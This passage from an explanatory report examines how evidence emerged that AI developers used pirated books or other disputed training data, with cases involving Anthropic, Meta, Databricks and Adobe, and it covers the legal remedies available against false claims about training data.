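Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, agreeing to pay about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books and to destroy the pirated files and its copies of them (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*, 2025). The terms on data apply to those files, not to the models. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026). Several appeals followed (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026).

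Most of the seven million copies led to no payment. Many were duplicates, and *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) limits payment to the copyright owners of books on an agreed list. To be listed, a book needed a standard identifying number and a timely US copyright registration, which many foreign authors don't have.

Piracy still turned out to be expensive. The settlement comes to about $214 for each of the seven million copies. If buying and scanning had cost $20 a copy (an assumed figure), the total would have been $140 million. By the calculation in the section on economic theory, piracy would have had a lower expected cost only if Anthropic had put its chance of paying such a settlement below about 9 percent.

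Meta's 2023 paper on the original LLaMA model named Books3 as training data, which gave Richard Kadrey and other authors evidence when they sued that July. In its paper on the next model, Meta wrote only that the data came from publicly available sources. More details emerged through discovery. In documents unsealed in January 2025, Meta employees described LibGen as pirated and recorded that they had approval to use it after the question went up to "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. An engineer had written that torrenting (downloading from other users' computers) on a company laptop did not feel right. The plaintiffs' lawyers later said Meta had downloaded more than 80 terabytes from pirate libraries. Meta did not deny the downloads and defended its training as fair use.

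Authors need some facts before they can use discovery to find more, because a court may dismiss a suit with too few facts before discovery begins. Authors suing the software company Databricks nearly failed at this point. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed their claim but let them amend it when discovery turned up more evidence, and in April 2026 he allowed it to go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors’ AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

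### How the facts came out

| Case | Where the evidence came from | How long it took | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly's AI-made pictures | Chat messages and employees | 7 months from commercial release | Admitted |
| SlimLM's sources | Adobe's own research paper | First suit about a year after the paper | Source admitted, infringement alleged |
| Media Manager | Its absence | 8 months from the announcement | Undisputed |
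| Common Crawl's removals | Reporter's search of a public archive | 2 years after the Times thought its articles were gone | Old files admittedly unedited, deception denied |
| Anthropic's pirated books | Discovery | Over 4 years from the first download | Judge's finding |
| Meta's pirated books | Discovery | 18 months from the start of the suit | Downloads undisputed |

These cases can't be used to estimate how often developers lie. If 100 developers claimed to use only licensed data and reporters exposed three of them, the number cheating could be three or 90. The cases also over-represent developers that were fairly open. Meta and Adobe faced suits after their researchers published the names of their datasets, and so did Apple, according to the pension fund. These suits give every developer a reason to describe its data more vaguely, as Meta did in its second paper.

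In most of these cases, the evidence was a chat message, research paper, archive or internal email that the organisation itself had written or stored. None of the cases began with a certificate, an official disclosure form or a statistical test on a finished model. Bria did disclose its borrowed text encoders in its August 2026 summary, but it did so voluntarily.

### Promises that held up

Some of the outside checks described earlier supported a company's claims, though reporters seldom write about promises that companies keep. ClaudeBot stayed out of Duke's closed pages, and OpenAI's page fetcher obeyed robots.txt in Cloudflare's test. The extraction results for Phi 4 also fit Microsoft's account of its data.

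All of these checks cover either a crawler's visits or a particular kind of text. No outsider appears to have confirmed that a commercial model was trained only on licensed work.

### What consumer-protection law could do

No consumer-protection authority appears to have acted against a developer for falsely claiming that its training data was licensed or not scraped. The closest cases come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that it had trained its face-recognition software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the company had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. In April 2025 the agency accused Workado of advertising its AI-text detector as trained on a wide range of writing, when the model suited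 only academic text. Both companies settled. The claims concerned how well the products worked, but the same law would cover a false claim that a developer had permission to use its data.

The FTC has to show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. It would be easy to show that Firefly's training data affected customers' choices, because Ashley Still, an Adobe senior vice president, said that business customers had thanked the company for "not stealing all of our intellectual property". It is harder to say whether Adobe misled them. Tushnet thinks the company did not have to reveal its training data as long as it did not mislead consumers.

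The Federal Trade Commission can also require more than Anthropic's settlement did. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo app that had allegedly misled users about face recognition, to delete both their pictures and the models built from them.

Shareholders can also sue, because American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors. The pension fund's suit relies on that law, and Daily Journal's *Adobe hit with derivative suit over AI training claims* (2026) reports another suit, filed in June, that accuses Adobe executives of misleading investors about training data. Both are derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to Adobe and not to the books' authors. The fund points out that Adobe's shares fell from $354.66 to $264.67 between the first two authors' suits, but such a fall can have many other causes.

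In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. EU countries also ban misleading commercial practices. Since 27 September 2026, a 2024 directive has required them to ban traders from showing consumers a label about a product's environmental or social qualities unless a public authority created it or it rests on a certification scheme with independent monitoring. No court seems to have decided whether "ethically trained" describes a social quality. If it does, a developer that showed consumers its own badge without such a scheme would be breaking the law even if everything it said about its data was true.
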